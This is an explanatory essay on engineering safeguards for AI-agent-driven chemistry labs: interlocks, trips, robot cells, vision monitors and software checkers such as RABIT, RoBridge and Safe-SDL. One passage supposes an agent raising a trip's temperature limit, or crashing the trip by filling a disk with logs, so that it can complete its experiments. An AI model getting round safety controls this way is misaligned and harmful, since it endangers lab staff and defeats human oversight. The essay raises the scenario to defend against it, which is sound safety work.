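| 50% | 0.005 | 2 times |
| All | 0.01 | None |

Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, says many plants use a *β* of 1 to 5 percent for well-chosen and well-installed equipment, but warns that it can be much higher without good engineering. When *β* is larger than *p*, shared failures are more common than coincidental ones. This is why, as the IEC notes, common causes normally dominate when a plant needs a large risk reduction, even if it has several layers. Better sensors of the same type lower *p*, so shared failures make up more of the remaining risk.

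If staff test two interlocks on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken in the weeks before that day. For two interlocks like the one above, with no shared failures, this raises the average chance that both are out of action from 0.0001 to 0.00013. The IEC recommends taking this effect into account, and staggering the tests reduces it without requiring extra tests.

### One model as planner and reviewer

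Suppose a language model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 in 100 plans, and a review by the same model misses 1 in 100 of those dangerous plans. If these errors were independent, 1 in 10,000 plans would pass review with a dangerous mistake. At 20,000 experiments a year, two dangerous plans would pass each year. But a model that wrongly treats a reagent as stable when planning is likely to do the same when reviewing. If the review misses half of the model's own dangerous mistakes, 100 dangerous plans would pass each year.

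The closest guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, ranks the dependence between a person who does a task and a person who checks it. Dependence is complete if there is no good reason why the checker would notice what the other person missed. It is high if the checker can work out the correct action independently but will probably make the same error. The guidance allows no credit for the check without a convincing argument for lower dependence. If an AI agent's work is checked by the same model with a different prompt, the dependence would seem to fall between complete and high. The guidance also warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work.

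IEC 61508 has a method for estimating shared failures, but IEC (2010) describes it as a method for hardware. A laboratory could estimate the overlap for its own models by collecting dangerous plans that the planning model produced and counting how many the reviewing model misses. Mistakes that researchers insert on purpose would make a poorer test, because the reviewing model doesn't tend to make those mistakes itself and may spot them easily.

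### Rough numbers and real choices

A reasonable objection to LOPA is that laboratories lack the data for it. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) contains failure rates from field experience, but they are for safety systems and for subsea and drilling equipment, and may not apply to a thermocouple that a robot lifts out of a flask 50 times a day. The estimates are also multiplied together, so if three are each too low by a factor of three, the calculated accident frequency is too low by a factor of 27. LOPA also treats errors as random, which may be wrong for an optimizer that keeps returning to conditions with high yields.

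These are good reasons to doubt that the example vessel will have exactly 0.02 accidents a year, but weaker reasons to avoid the calculation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes the numerical levels as an objective target for comparing alternative designs, though it states that engineers can assess many design and software faults only qualitatively. Some industrial data should also apply to laboratories, since the CCPS handbook's chapter *Automated Shut-down Systems* describes many of the problems with such systems as directly transferable between laboratories and plants. A fast laboratory soon collects its own data too. An error that occurs once in 1,000 experiments would turn up about 20 times in the agent's first year. An interlock failure that occurs once in 50 years would probably not appear in that time, so published figures matter most for the safeguards.

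The choice between a paddle sensor and a second thermocouple is a fair test of how useful rough figures are. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 experiments, the vessel receives a dangerous amount of B without being stirred. Neither existing safeguard would detect this. The single thermocouple still slips out of the liquid once in 20 years. Each new sensor would prevent nearly all the accidents in its row.

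| Sensor | Accidents it could prevent per year at 200 experiments | Accidents it could prevent per year at 20,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle sensor | 0.02 | 2 |
| Second thermocouple | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the chemist's pace, the figures are too close to show which sensor is better. At the agent's pace, the paddle sensor prevents 40 times as many accidents, and it would still prevent more if the laboratory had overestimated the stirring problem tenfold. This ranking depends on the thermocouple slipping with age. If it slips when a robot cleans the vessel, accidents from slipping also become 100 times as frequent, and the figures are again too close to choose between the sensors. The laboratory can check whether cleaning causes the slip by watching the robot clean the vessel, which is much easier than measuring either accident rate.

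## Interlocks and safe states

A second thermocouple prevents accidents only if something acts on its reading. In the example vessel, the interlock does this by stopping the dosing pump at 80 °C. An interlock consists of a sensor, logic that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, which physically stops the process. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes in its guidance on control systems that the final element is often the least reliable part.

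Engineers usually use the word "trip" for an interlock that forces a safe state, such as the 80 °C switch. A blocking interlock prevents a dangerous action, such as starting the pump while the stirrer is not turning.

### A trip for the example vessel

The trip needs its own thermocouple, connected to a temperature relay, which opens a contact in the pump's power supply at a set temperature. HSE recommends that a trip act directly on the switch that powers the motor, because programmable motor controllers can fail in unpredicted ways. Cutting the power also stops the pump if it sticks on and ignores its stop command, a failure listed in the FMEA. If the reagent bottle stands higher than the vessel, B may keep flowing through a stopped pump, so the same circuit should hold open a valve that springs shut when the current stops.

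Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip". The pump can run only while current flows through the circuit, so a blown fuse or a broken wire stops the experiment instead of removing the protection unnoticed. The relay should likewise treat a broken thermocouple as a high temperature. A thermocouple that slips out of the liquid is harder to detect because it still gives a believable reading. HSE suggests comparing the trip's measurement with the control system's. In the example, an alarm when the two differ by 5 degrees would probably reveal the fault before the trip was needed.

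After it acts, the trip should latch, meaning it stays tripped until a person resets it at the vessel. Without a latch, the pump would restart as soon as the mixture cooled to 79 °C and feed B into a vessel that had just overheated for unknown reasons. The reset should make the pump available again without starting it. Otherwise, a dose still in the scheduler's queue could enter the vessel while the person was standing there.

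*PUDA* (2026), a system that connects coding agents to laboratory hardware, lets the agent inspect an error, reset the device if people have reviewed a reset command for it, and revise the next protocol. Letting the agent reset the device is sensible when a camera disconnects, but the laboratory should not provide a reset command for a high-temperature trip.

The temperature trip does little about unmixed B collecting in the vessel, so the vessel also needs a blocking interlock that lets the feed pump run only while the paddle is turning. HSE recommends measuring the stirrer's torque, the twisting force on its shaft, because the shaft still turns at the right speed after the blades have come off. For the coolant, HSE recommends measuring the flow instead of checking whether the coolant pump is on.

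### Keeping the trip out of the agent's reach

A laboratory can put a limit in three places:

| Type | How it works | Who can change the limit | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired trip | A relay contact interrupts the pump's power | Someone at the bench | Handles only simple conditions |
| Safety controller | A separate programmable device, built to a safety standard, reads several sensors and cuts power | Someone with its programming tool and password | Mistakes in its program |
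| Limit in device firmware | The pump or hotplate rejects settings above a maximum | Possibly anyone who can send it settings or updates | Often shares a processor and a sensor with normal control |

A hardwired trip is enough when an interlock involves only one temperature and one pump. A safety controller makes sense when the right action depends on several things, such as the temperature, the coolant flow and whether a door is open. Firmware limits are worth setting because they cost nothing, but they deserve little credit as a separate layer of protection.

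Whichever type the laboratory chooses, the path from sensor to final element must not pass through a computer that the agent can write to. Suppose the trip keeps ending an agent's most promising experiments, and the 80 °C limit is in a configuration file. The agent might raise the limit to 85 °C to complete its campaign, without intending harm. People under pressure to finish a job do similar things. The agent could also disable the trip without changing the limit, for example by filling the computer's disk with log files until the program that reads the thermocouple stops.

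HSE's guidance, which predates language-model agents, warns that a remote diagnostic link can endanger a plant by changing the software or settings of its safety functions. An agent with write access has the same kind of link. The trip can still send its temperature and status to the agent, as long as nothing can be sent back. One test is to switch off every computer the agent can log in to, warm the trip's thermocouple, and see whether the pump still loses power.

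*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-chemistry robot with software that checks each request from the agent. The software rejects conditions outside the robot's current capabilities, and a technician on site must certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry starts. The checking software runs on the same computer as the robot's control software, so one crash could stop both. Liu and colleagues also prevent their agent from reaching the instrument directly or changing its limits. Checks like these can stop many bad requests before they reach the equipment, but they don't replace a trip that still works when the software has failed.

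### Proof tests and bypasses

A proof test is a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the interlock had to act. HSE recommends testing the whole chain under the conditions in which it would trip. For the example vessel, this means putting the thermocouple in a heated block at 85 °C and confirming that liquid stops leaving the pump. Pressing a test button on the relay would not check the thermocouple or the valve.

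HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that periodic tests sometimes fail to reveal every hidden fault, for example because a full test would destroy the device or expose workers to another hazard. The usual approximation for the average probability of failure on demand becomes:

*P* = *λ* · [*C* · *T*/2 + (1 − *C*) · *L*/2]

Here *λ* is the number of dangerous failures per year, *C* is the share of them that the test can reveal, *T* is the number of years between tests, and *L* is the number of years before someone replaces the interlock. With one failure in 50 years, as before, and replacement after ten years:

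| Time between tests | Test reveals every fault | Test reveals 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.011 |
| Four days | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

This limits how much a fast laboratory can gain by having a robot test the interlock every few days. If the test misses one fault in ten, even constant testing can't bring the probability below 0.01. The laboratory would do better to improve the test or replace the interlock more often.

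A proof test can also leave the interlock broken. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a petrol tank had a level gauge and an independent switch that was supposed to shut the inlet valves if the tank became too full. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after periodic tests the lever was either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. When the gauge stuck one night, nothing stopped the filling. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion that followed injured over 40 people.

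Laboratories sometimes have to disable an interlock, for example to calibrate its thermocouple. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that under IEC 61511 such a bypass needs a time limit and compensating measures, meaning other protection while the bypass lasts. HSE adds that someone should authorise, record and review it. In the example vessel, a key switch could start a one-hour timer that restores the trip, with B disconnected until then. The agent should be able to see that a bypass is active but not to start one.

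The time limit matters because a forgotten bypass quickly adds more risk than the interlock's ordinary faults. One week without the trip adds 7/365, or 0.019, to that year's average probability of failure, nearly tripling it from 0.01 to 0.029. At Buncefield, tanks had operated for months without working high-level switches and staff had given up logging regular faults, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body.

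### Choosing the safe state

Deciding what an interlock should stop is harder than building the circuit to stop it. Cutting all power to the bench, the obvious emergency action, would stop not only the pump in the example vessel but also the coolant and the stirrer.

Suppose the mixture passes 80 °C with 0.5 moles of unreacted B per litre. Reacting that much B can warm the mixture by 42 degrees. If the reaction is heating the mixture by 2 degrees a minute and the jacket can cool it by 3, the temperature falls as long as the coolant flows. If the power is cut, the mixture heats up towards 122 °C and decomposes. The trip should therefore stop the pump and any heater but leave the coolant and the stirrer running. It should never restart a stirrer that has stopped, because B may have collected unmixed.

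De-energising is right for the pump, but cooling is what HSE calls an active measure, meaning it has to keep working to maintain the safe state. Active measures depend on utilities such as electricity and water, which HSE counts as part of the protective system. A power cut would stop the coolant however well the trip was designed. The laboratory could add a battery, after testing that it lasts until the B has reacted, or it could keep unreacted B below the 0.48 moles per litre that the vessel can tolerate at 80 °C without cooling. The second option is more dependable because no equipment has to work when the power fails.

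A reasonable rule for each hazard is to stop whatever feeds it and keep whatever removes or contains it working. The laboratory then has to check that the resulting state will remain safe, with the power off, until somebody can get there, which could take hours at night.

| Hazard | Stop | Keep | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway in the vessel | Dosing pump and heater | Coolant, stirrer if already turning, ventilation | Cooling needs power |
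| Burst coolant hose | Coolant, dosing pump and heater | Stirrer if already turning, ventilation | Vessel loses its cooling while B is still reacting |
| Solvent leak | Solvent supply and heater | Ventilation | Switching equipment on or off can make a spark |
| Person inside the robot's reach | Robot arm | Ventilation, and cooling of any reaction | Arm may be holding an open sample |

The coolant has to do opposite things in the first two rows, so no single emergency action can suit both. Buncefield illustrates the difficulty in the third row. Pressing the fire alarm button there also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the petrol vapour. The *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* recommends that the hazard analysis cover the shutdown system too, including the ways it could fail. A HAZOP team could treat the tripped vessel as another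 node and apply the guidewords to it.

### Robot cells

A robot cell is the space in which an arm works, usually behind a fence or clear panels. A switch on the guard door stops the arm when somebody opens it. Cells without a door can use a light beam or a scanner, which has to detect a person early enough for the arm to stop before they come within its reach. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the sensor must detect them at least 0.8 metres before that point. A speed limit reduces both the stopping time and the force of a collision. The limit should be set in the robot's safety controller, because a limit in the script disappears when an agent writes a new script.

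Stopping the arm protects people from being hit, but it may leave an open sample in the gripper. If 10 millilitres of acetone evaporate into a sealed cell of one cubic metre, the vapour reaches about 0.3 percent of the air. That is well below the 2.5 percent at which acetone can burn, though vapour close to the vial can reach that level. Even 0.3 percent is several times the workplace limits for all-day exposure. The cell therefore needs ventilation that keeps running when the arm stops, and a gripper that stays closed without power. Capping vials before the arm moves them would remove most of the problem.

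For planned visits, a door lock can give the arm time to put the sample down. When a person presses a button to request entry, the arm finishes its movement and parks before the door unlocks. An emergency stop must still halt the arm immediately, and anyone inside must always be able to get out.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the people who build a robot into a working cell. In a university laboratory, the integrator may well be a doctoral student. According to The Robot Report, Part 2 covers safeguarding methods and emphasises risk assessment, so a laboratory that buys an arm meeting Part 1 still has to assess and safeguard the cell built around it.

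The revision spells out much that the previous edition left implicit. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a Machine Design article from a robot maker, says the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists cybersecurity among the additions where it affects robot safety, which matters for any arm that takes commands from an agent over a network.

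According to ANSI, the American version of the standard also uses "collaborative" to describe an application instead of a type of robot. This suits laboratories well because a slow, light arm that stops on contact may be safe to work beside when it carries a sealed plate, but is dangerous when it carries a needle or an open vial of acid.

### Cameras as safeguards

Cameras can detect some hazards that fixed sensors miss, such as a person who has collapsed. Can a camera count as an interlock if an AI model interprets its images?

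*Chemist Eye* describes a monitoring system for a University of Liverpool laboratory with three mobile robots. Some of its stations have colour and depth cameras and loudspeakers, and others have infrared cameras aimed at equipment such as hotplates. A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, judges whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone is on the floor. If someone is on the floor, or an infrared camera measures a temperature above a set limit, the model uses a map to choose new positions for the robots, and the system messages the staff. The researchers tested the system with recorded video and simulated events because real fires would have been too dangerous.

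*Chemist Eye* reports 88 percent for spotting hazards and 95 percent for decisions. An earlier version, from August 2025, reported 97 percent for spotting hazards, before the team added scenes with several people and blocked views. The 88 percent combines misses with false alarms, and the balance between the two varies. In the harder scenes, one model recognised 97 percent of people on the floor but only 77 percent of people without a lab coat.

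The 95 percent for decisions depends on ordinary software, which removed positions near people and hazards from the model's list of options. Without a list, the models chose acceptable positions in two to six of every ten trials. Even with the shortened list, one of the two models succeeded in only three to five of ten trials when the simulated emergency was an injured person. The paper concludes that these models are "not yet trustworthy" for autonomous safety decisions, and that smoke detectors and emergency shut-offs remain the primary protection.

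If we take 88 percent as the detection rate, the system misses 12 hazards in 100. That is a probability of failure on demand of 0.12, which reduces the risk about eightfold, just short of the tenfold reduction that the lowest safety integrity level requires. The system would both spot a hazard and decide correctly 84 percent of the time (0.88 × 0.95), so it would fail about one time in six. The third safeguard that the agent's laboratory needed in the LOPA could fail at most one time in 20.

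An eightfold reduction would still be worth having if the misses were random, but they probably aren't, because a person lying behind a bench stays hidden in every image. The system also depends on Wi-Fi to send its data to one central computer. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* points out that safeguards that reduce risk by less than a factor of ten still contribute to safety, but that there is very little guidance on managing them. A laboratory should install such a system for the accidents it may catch, but leave it out when calculating whether the other safeguards are sufficient.

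The infrared cameras come closest to being an interlock. Without using an AI model, they compare a temperature with a threshold (55 °C in the tests) and report the result in about 0.3 seconds. Such a camera could become a true interlock if it were wired to a relay that cuts a hotplate's power. The vision-language models took roughly 3 to 10 seconds to answer in the first tests, which is fast enough when a person is on the floor but too slow when solvent is burning.

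*PREVENT*, also from Liverpool, puts the sensors on the robot itself. A small image-recognition network, trained on photographs of the robot's tasks, checks whether the scene looks normal, and a gas sensor measures solvent vapour. While the robot is driving, an alarm from either stops the robot. A vision-language model then classifies the hazard, and the robot either continues or waits for a person's permission. Tested separately, the gas sensor and the trained image models were right 88 to 98 percent of the time. The combined system detected every hazard in 30 runs with staged hazards and raised no false alarms in 30 runs without them.

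This is a better result than *Chemist Eye*'s, but 30 runs is a small sample. A system that missed 9.5 percent of hazards would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all 30. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a miss, and the hazards would have to include kinds that were absent from the models' training data. *PREVENT* acknowledges that the models need further training for each new task.

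*PREVENT* also lets the vision-language model cancel a stop, which reduces interruptions but creates another way to miss a hazard. This may be acceptable for a mobile robot with capped vials. For the example vessel, it could be reasonable to let a camera trigger the trip but never reset it.

### Trips that happen too often

False alarms motivated *PREVENT* and led the Berlinguette Lab to give up its sensors. In *Chemist Eye*'s harder scenes, the model that detected 97 percent of people on the floor also misjudged 17 percent of those standing. At 12 seconds per image, one standing person would trigger about 50 false alarms an hour, and people would soon switch the alarm off, unless the software required several images to give the same result.

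A trip that acts without cause, called a nuisance trip, is a design fault, and telling staff not to bypass it does not fix the fault. The limit may be set too close to normal operation. If the agent finds its best yields at 79 °C and the temperature ordinarily varies by 2 degrees, an 80 °C trip will often stop good experiments. Raising the trip would use up the margin below the decomposition temperature, so the laboratory should instead lower the highest temperature the agent may request, perhaps to 75 °C.

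If the sensor itself is unreliable, engineers can use several and let them vote. Suppose each thermocouple misses one dangerous temperature in 100 and falsely reads high in one experiment in 1,000, independently of the others:

| Pump stops when | Dangerous temperatures missed | False trips in 20,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads high | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Either of two reads high | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
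| Both of two read high | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three read high | 1 in 3,400 | 0.06 |

A second sensor improves either safety or convenience at the expense of the other, while a third improves both. Real thermocouples share some causes of failure, so the gains would be smaller, but two more thermocouples cost little compared with 20 interrupted experiments a year. The laboratory should log every trip and its cause. If an interlock trips without reason three times in a month, someone can then repair it before a student bypasses it with a piece of wire.

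## Software checks between the agent and the instrument

An interlock acts only after something in the laboratory has reached a dangerous value, and by then the experiment is usually lost. Software between the agent and the instruments can reject a bad request before any liquid moves, so the interlock has to act less often. But the software can check only what somebody has described in advance. Published designs differ mainly in what they describe. Some cover the positions of doors and robot arms, others who may use an instrument or which chemical is in which vial, and one tries to cover how fast a reaction heats up.

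### RABIT: conditions for every action

RABIT, which Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab and described in 2024, is an early example. It intercepts each command in an experiment script and compares it with a set of rules. The team took the rules from three months of recorded robot commands, from checks researchers had already written into their scripts, and from the researchers themselves, who made the final decision when the sources disagreed. This produced 11 general rules and four that apply only to the Hein Lab. One of the four allows a vial into the centrifuge only if a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

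Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action starts, and a postcondition, which should hold once it has finished:

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm into the dosing device | The device's door is open | The arm is inside |
| Pick up a vial | The gripper is empty | The gripper holds a vial |
| Put down a vial | The gripper holds a vial | The gripper is empty |

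RABIT applies them in a loop:

1. Read the state of every device.
2. Take the next command and compare its precondition with the current state. If the precondition does not hold, stop the experiment and alert the user.
3. If the command moves an arm, simulate the path and stop if the arm would hit something. Without a simulator, check only that the destination is free.
4. Use the postcondition to work out what the state should be afterwards, then send the command.
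5. Read the devices again. If the state differs from the expected one, report a malfunction and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Step 5 addresses the mistake in the STPA example, where the agent took "accepted" to mean that the stirrer was running. A laboratory with a paddle sensor could add a rule that the feed may start only while the paddle is turning. RABIT would then check the command against a sensor reading instead of an assumption.

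In a test of RABIT by Wattoo and colleagues, a collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working scripts, imitating errors a naive programmer might make. The team ran the altered scripts on a test bench with cheaper robot arms and with toys or cardboard models in place of the real devices. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 changes at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator.

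RABIT caught every error involving the dosing device's door, the part that had broken at the Hein Lab, but it missed some collisions. It did not detect when one arm drove into another, because each arm had its own coordinate system and converting between them gave an average error of 3 centimetres. The team worked around this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between them. In another script, the collaborator had lowered a pick-up position slightly. RABIT raised the alarm when the gripper was empty but did not prevent a held vial from hitting the platform, because its rules did not account for the length a held object adds to the arm.

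One arm silently ignored commands to go to a position it couldn't reach. Programmers often add an intermediate position to steer the arm around an obstacle, so an arm that skips it may hit the obstacle on the way to the next position. The simulator caught this error. No version of RABIT detected when the arm failed to pick up a vial and carried out the rest of the experiment with an empty gripper, because nothing measured whether the gripper held anything.

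Wattoo and colleagues also sorted the errors by the damage they could do. The modified version, without the simulator, gave these results:

| Possible damage | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |
| Platform, walls or cheap objects | 6 | 4 |
| Glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |

RABIT caught all six of the most severe errors, which is encouraging, but a tool that missed 39 percent of such errors would still have a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The team also used the same 16 errors to improve RABIT and to measure the improvement, so RABIT would probably do worse on new errors. The paper warns against reading the detection rate as the chance of catching an unsafe action in practice. If the rate is read that way anyway, three misses in 16 is a probability of failure on demand of 0.19. The LOPA for the example vessel assumed a software check that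 misses one dangerous situation in ten. With RABIT's figure, the estimate of accidents caused by the agent would rise from 0.02 a year to nearly 0.04.

RABIT raised no false alarms in these tests, which matters given the Berlinguette Lab's experience with sensors. It adds about 0.03 seconds to each command, or 2 seconds with the simulator; the 2 seconds are mostly due to the simulator's graphical interface. To set it up, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the devices, and the developers spent another four correcting the descriptions. One mistake was a minus sign in a position, so the descriptions can contain the kind of error that RABIT is supposed to catch.

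One of the general rules sets a maximum for values such as temperature and stirring speed, so RABIT could refuse a hotplate setting that is too high. Its description of a container does not record how far a reaction has gone, so it could not use an excess of unreacted B in the vessel as a reason to refuse a dose.

In 2024, Wattoo and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories. By November 2026, Liu and colleagues could list several later approaches. Some keep the conversation with a language model separate from authorized execution, some put fixed tools between the model's output and scientific software, and some check generated procedures against hardware limits.

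### The Toronto agent: permission, ownership and duplicates

RABIT checks scripts that people wrote. The agent at the University of Toronto decides for itself which sample to measure next, so Liu and colleagues also had to control what it is allowed to ask for. Each request passes through four stages:

| Stage | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Agent process, on the laboratory server | Form of the request, emergency stop, whether the researcher has enabled the agent, approved campaign limits, measurement method |
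| Database service | Whether the user has access to the project and the sample exists |
| Device service, on the instrument's computer | Whether someone else is using the instrument, whether the method is on the approved list, room in the queue, state of the instrument |
| Check after submission | Whether the measurement actually started |

During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Three exactly repeated an earlier call, and three were for samples already in the queue. Two conflicted with another session that was using the instrument, and two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed. One came when the queue was full. The other was a request for an injection, made before the researcher had enabled the agent to act. Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. After the refused injection, for example,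 it posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review.

Half of the refusals concerned duplicates. On this instrument, a duplicate wastes a few minutes and a fraction of a microlitre of sample, but in the example vessel a duplicate dose could double the amount of B, the last deviation in the HAZOP table. Blocking repeats would probably be the Toronto software's most useful function for a laboratory that runs reactions.

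All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the software had nothing to refuse during most of the agent's long unattended stretch. This reflects well on the agent, but it means the campaign barely tested some of the checks. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed the injection limit, so nobody has seen either check refuse a real request. Only the agent process seems to enforce the injection limit, whereas the device service checks the method a second time. A researcher changed the injection limit during the campaign by writing directly to the campaign record, outside the approval procedure.

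Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are "operational rather than chemical". The software controls which actions reach the instrument but does not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. In this campaign, people made the chemical judgement. The agent proposed which oxidants to test, experimental chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared every reaction by hand in wells that held 0.2 millilitres.

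Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested. As designed, it blocks new requests and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it lets a running injection finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement. If the same software controlled the example vessel and treated a dose as one job, the pump would keep running for two hours after someone pressed the emergency stop just after dosing began. A laboratory that copies this design for reactions needs a separate stop that acts on the equipment, and should give the software button a name that doesn't imply it does the same.

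### RoBridge: one robot and one certified layout

*La Agente Óptima* (Müller et al., 2026) connects an agent to a flow-chemistry robot that both carries out reactions and measures them. The paper's checking software, RoBridge, treats the robot as always in one of nine phases, such as ready, running, waiting for a technician or under maintenance. It rejects any request that doesn't fit the current phase and names the action that would change the phase, so the agent can usually recover without help.

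RoBridge allows only one active campaign at a time. An agent can queue many experiments within that campaign, but RoBridge rejects a request to start a second campaign instead of queuing it. This prevents two users from each assuming that the vials are arranged for their own chemistry.

RoBridge takes its limits from the robot's current configuration. In a five-day campaign in July 2026, the operator's file allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100 percent. RoBridge reported that the installed lamps had only five settings, and the agent planned its experiments around those. If the limits had been in the agent's instructions, someone would have had to remember to update them whenever the equipment changed.

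The software can't determine whether a vial contains what the plan says, so RoBridge requires a technician to certify that it does. The agent fills in a form listing the chemicals, stock solutions and vials. RoBridge checks the form for mistakes such as two vials in one position or a mistyped chemical registry number. It then opens a window on the robot's own screen, where the technician logs in with a name and PIN, corrects the layout to match the machine, and signs it. Nobody can open that window over the network, so neither the agent nor a remote colleague can sign for the technician.

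A technician's signed certification of the layout protects against using the wrong bottle better than a label alone, and it records who checked. But a technician who has certified the same layout 50 times may stop comparing every vial. A barcode scan would help catch the mismatches they miss.

RoBridge also limits how often the robot can fail and start again. After most crashes, it restarts the campaign automatically, because the usual cause is a lost connection or a sensor that was slow to reply. It does not restart after errors that are bound to recur, such as an impossible recipe. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it waits for a person. It matches faults by the kind of error and the device involved, ignoring the rest of the message, which contains volumes and times that change on every run. The count of repeated faults is stored on disk, so restarting the server doesn't clear it.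 Only a successful run or a person taking charge of the robot resets it.

Saving the count prevents a person or an agent from resetting it by restarting the software, which is often the first thing they try. For the example vessel, though, even one automatic restart could be unsafe. If the stirrer's connection drops for ten minutes while B is flowing, B may collect unmixed, and restarting the campaign would restart the stirrer. The rule for restarting should therefore depend on which device failed.

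The July campaign also revealed a gap in the checks. In the first experiment, the agent's program requested a spectrometer acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. RoBridge accepted the request, but the spectrometer rejected it at the analysis stage. The time was correct for the fluorine measurement the operator wanted, but the request didn't specify a measurement type, so the robot used a default type that doesn't accept 1.64 seconds. The program had queued a second experiment with the same error before the agent stopped the campaign. The agent then changed the time to 1.6 seconds, and the operator had to explain that the measurement type was wrong, not the time.

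Here the result was one failed experiment, but checking settings one at a time could be dangerous in the example vessel. A check with separate limits of 1.4 mol/L and 80 °C would allow a run at both limits. If cooling then failed with half of B unreacted, the mixture could reach 138 °C.

### Safe-SDL: simulating a plan before it runs

*Safe-SDL*, from February 2026, is a proposed design that tries to include the chemistry. It begins with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. This is much the same as an operating envelope, written as a list of inequalities:

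*cᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0

Here *x* stands for everything relevant about the laboratory, such as temperatures, positions and stocks of chemicals, and each *cᵢ* is one requirement. A single requirement can involve several quantities, so it can express the combinations that separate limits miss. For the example vessel, one requirement could be

*T* + 83*b* − 120 ≤ 0

where *b* is the amount of unreacted B in moles per litre. It means that the mixture must stay below 120 °C even if the coolant fails and all the remaining B reacts.

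Each operation then goes through a protocol that *Safe-SDL* models on database transactions. The software records the request, reserves the devices involved, simulates the operation and checks that the simulated operation stays within the limits. It sends the commands only after these steps, monitors the equipment while they run, and then confirms that the result matches the plan. In the STPA example, if taking a sample reserved the whole vessel until the stirrer was running again, the agent could not start the feed while the arm was in the way.

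*Safe-SDL* provides for a rollback when an operation goes wrong halfway, much as a database undoes an incomplete transaction, but software cannot remove a chemical that has already been mixed in. Aborting a chemical operation therefore has to mean going to a safe state, which somebody must have worked out beforehand for each step.

The simulation runs on a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that sensor readings keep up to date. In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The twin predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the plan, and the planner spreads the addition over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the run, and its closing note defers results from real deployments to future versions. The example is therefore best read as an illustration of how the design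 should work.

A twin's predictions also depend on accurate reaction data. Suppose the example vessel contains 0.6 mol/L of unreacted B at 60 °C when the coolant fails. With a reaction heat of 150 kJ/mol, the twin predicts a peak of 110 °C and approves the plan. If the agent has switched to a new reagent that releases 300 kJ/mol and nobody has updated the model, the real peak would be 160 °C, not counting heat from the decomposition. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions until someone has measured them. The laboratory therefore still needs the measurements that the HAZOP called for.

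Other laboratory simulators mostly model movement. RABIT's simulator represents devices as boxes and checks whether the arm would hit them. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, PRISM, whose digital twin covers the transfer of plates between instruments but not the behavior of liquid inside a pipette.

### Barrier functions on the example vessel

A simulation checks a plan before the experiment starts. *Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions, a method from control theory, for checks during the experiment. A barrier function measures how far the system is from a limit, and the software restricts how quickly that distance may shrink.

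For the 80 °C limit, the simplest choice is *h* = 80 − *T*, the number of degrees left. The rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a rate constant that the designer chooses. Since *h* falls exactly as fast as the temperature rises, the rule amounts to

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ* · (80 − *T*)

Suppose the mixture is at 75 °C and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. The heating rate then cannot exceed 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C per minute. If the agent requests 2 °C per minute, the software reduces the rate to 0.5 °C per minute, the permitted value closest to the request.

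| Temperature | Fastest heating allowed | Request for 2 °C per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 3 °C per minute | Passes unchanged |
| 60 °C | 2 °C per minute | Passes unchanged |
| 70 °C | 1 °C per minute | Cut to 1 |
| 75 °C | 0.5 °C per minute | Cut to 0.5 |
| 79 °C | 0.1 °C per minute | Cut to 0.1 |
| 80 °C | None | Cut to 0 |

A mixture that always heats as fast as the rule allows would go from 75 °C to 78.2 °C in ten minutes and approach 80 °C without reaching it. But the software has to keep recalculating the allowed rate, because if it set 0.5 °C per minute and then crashed, the mixture would pass 80 °C after ten minutes. With *γ* at 0.5 per minute, the agent could take the mixture from 75 °C to 79 °C in about three minutes instead of 16, which leaves much less time for anyone to notice a problem.

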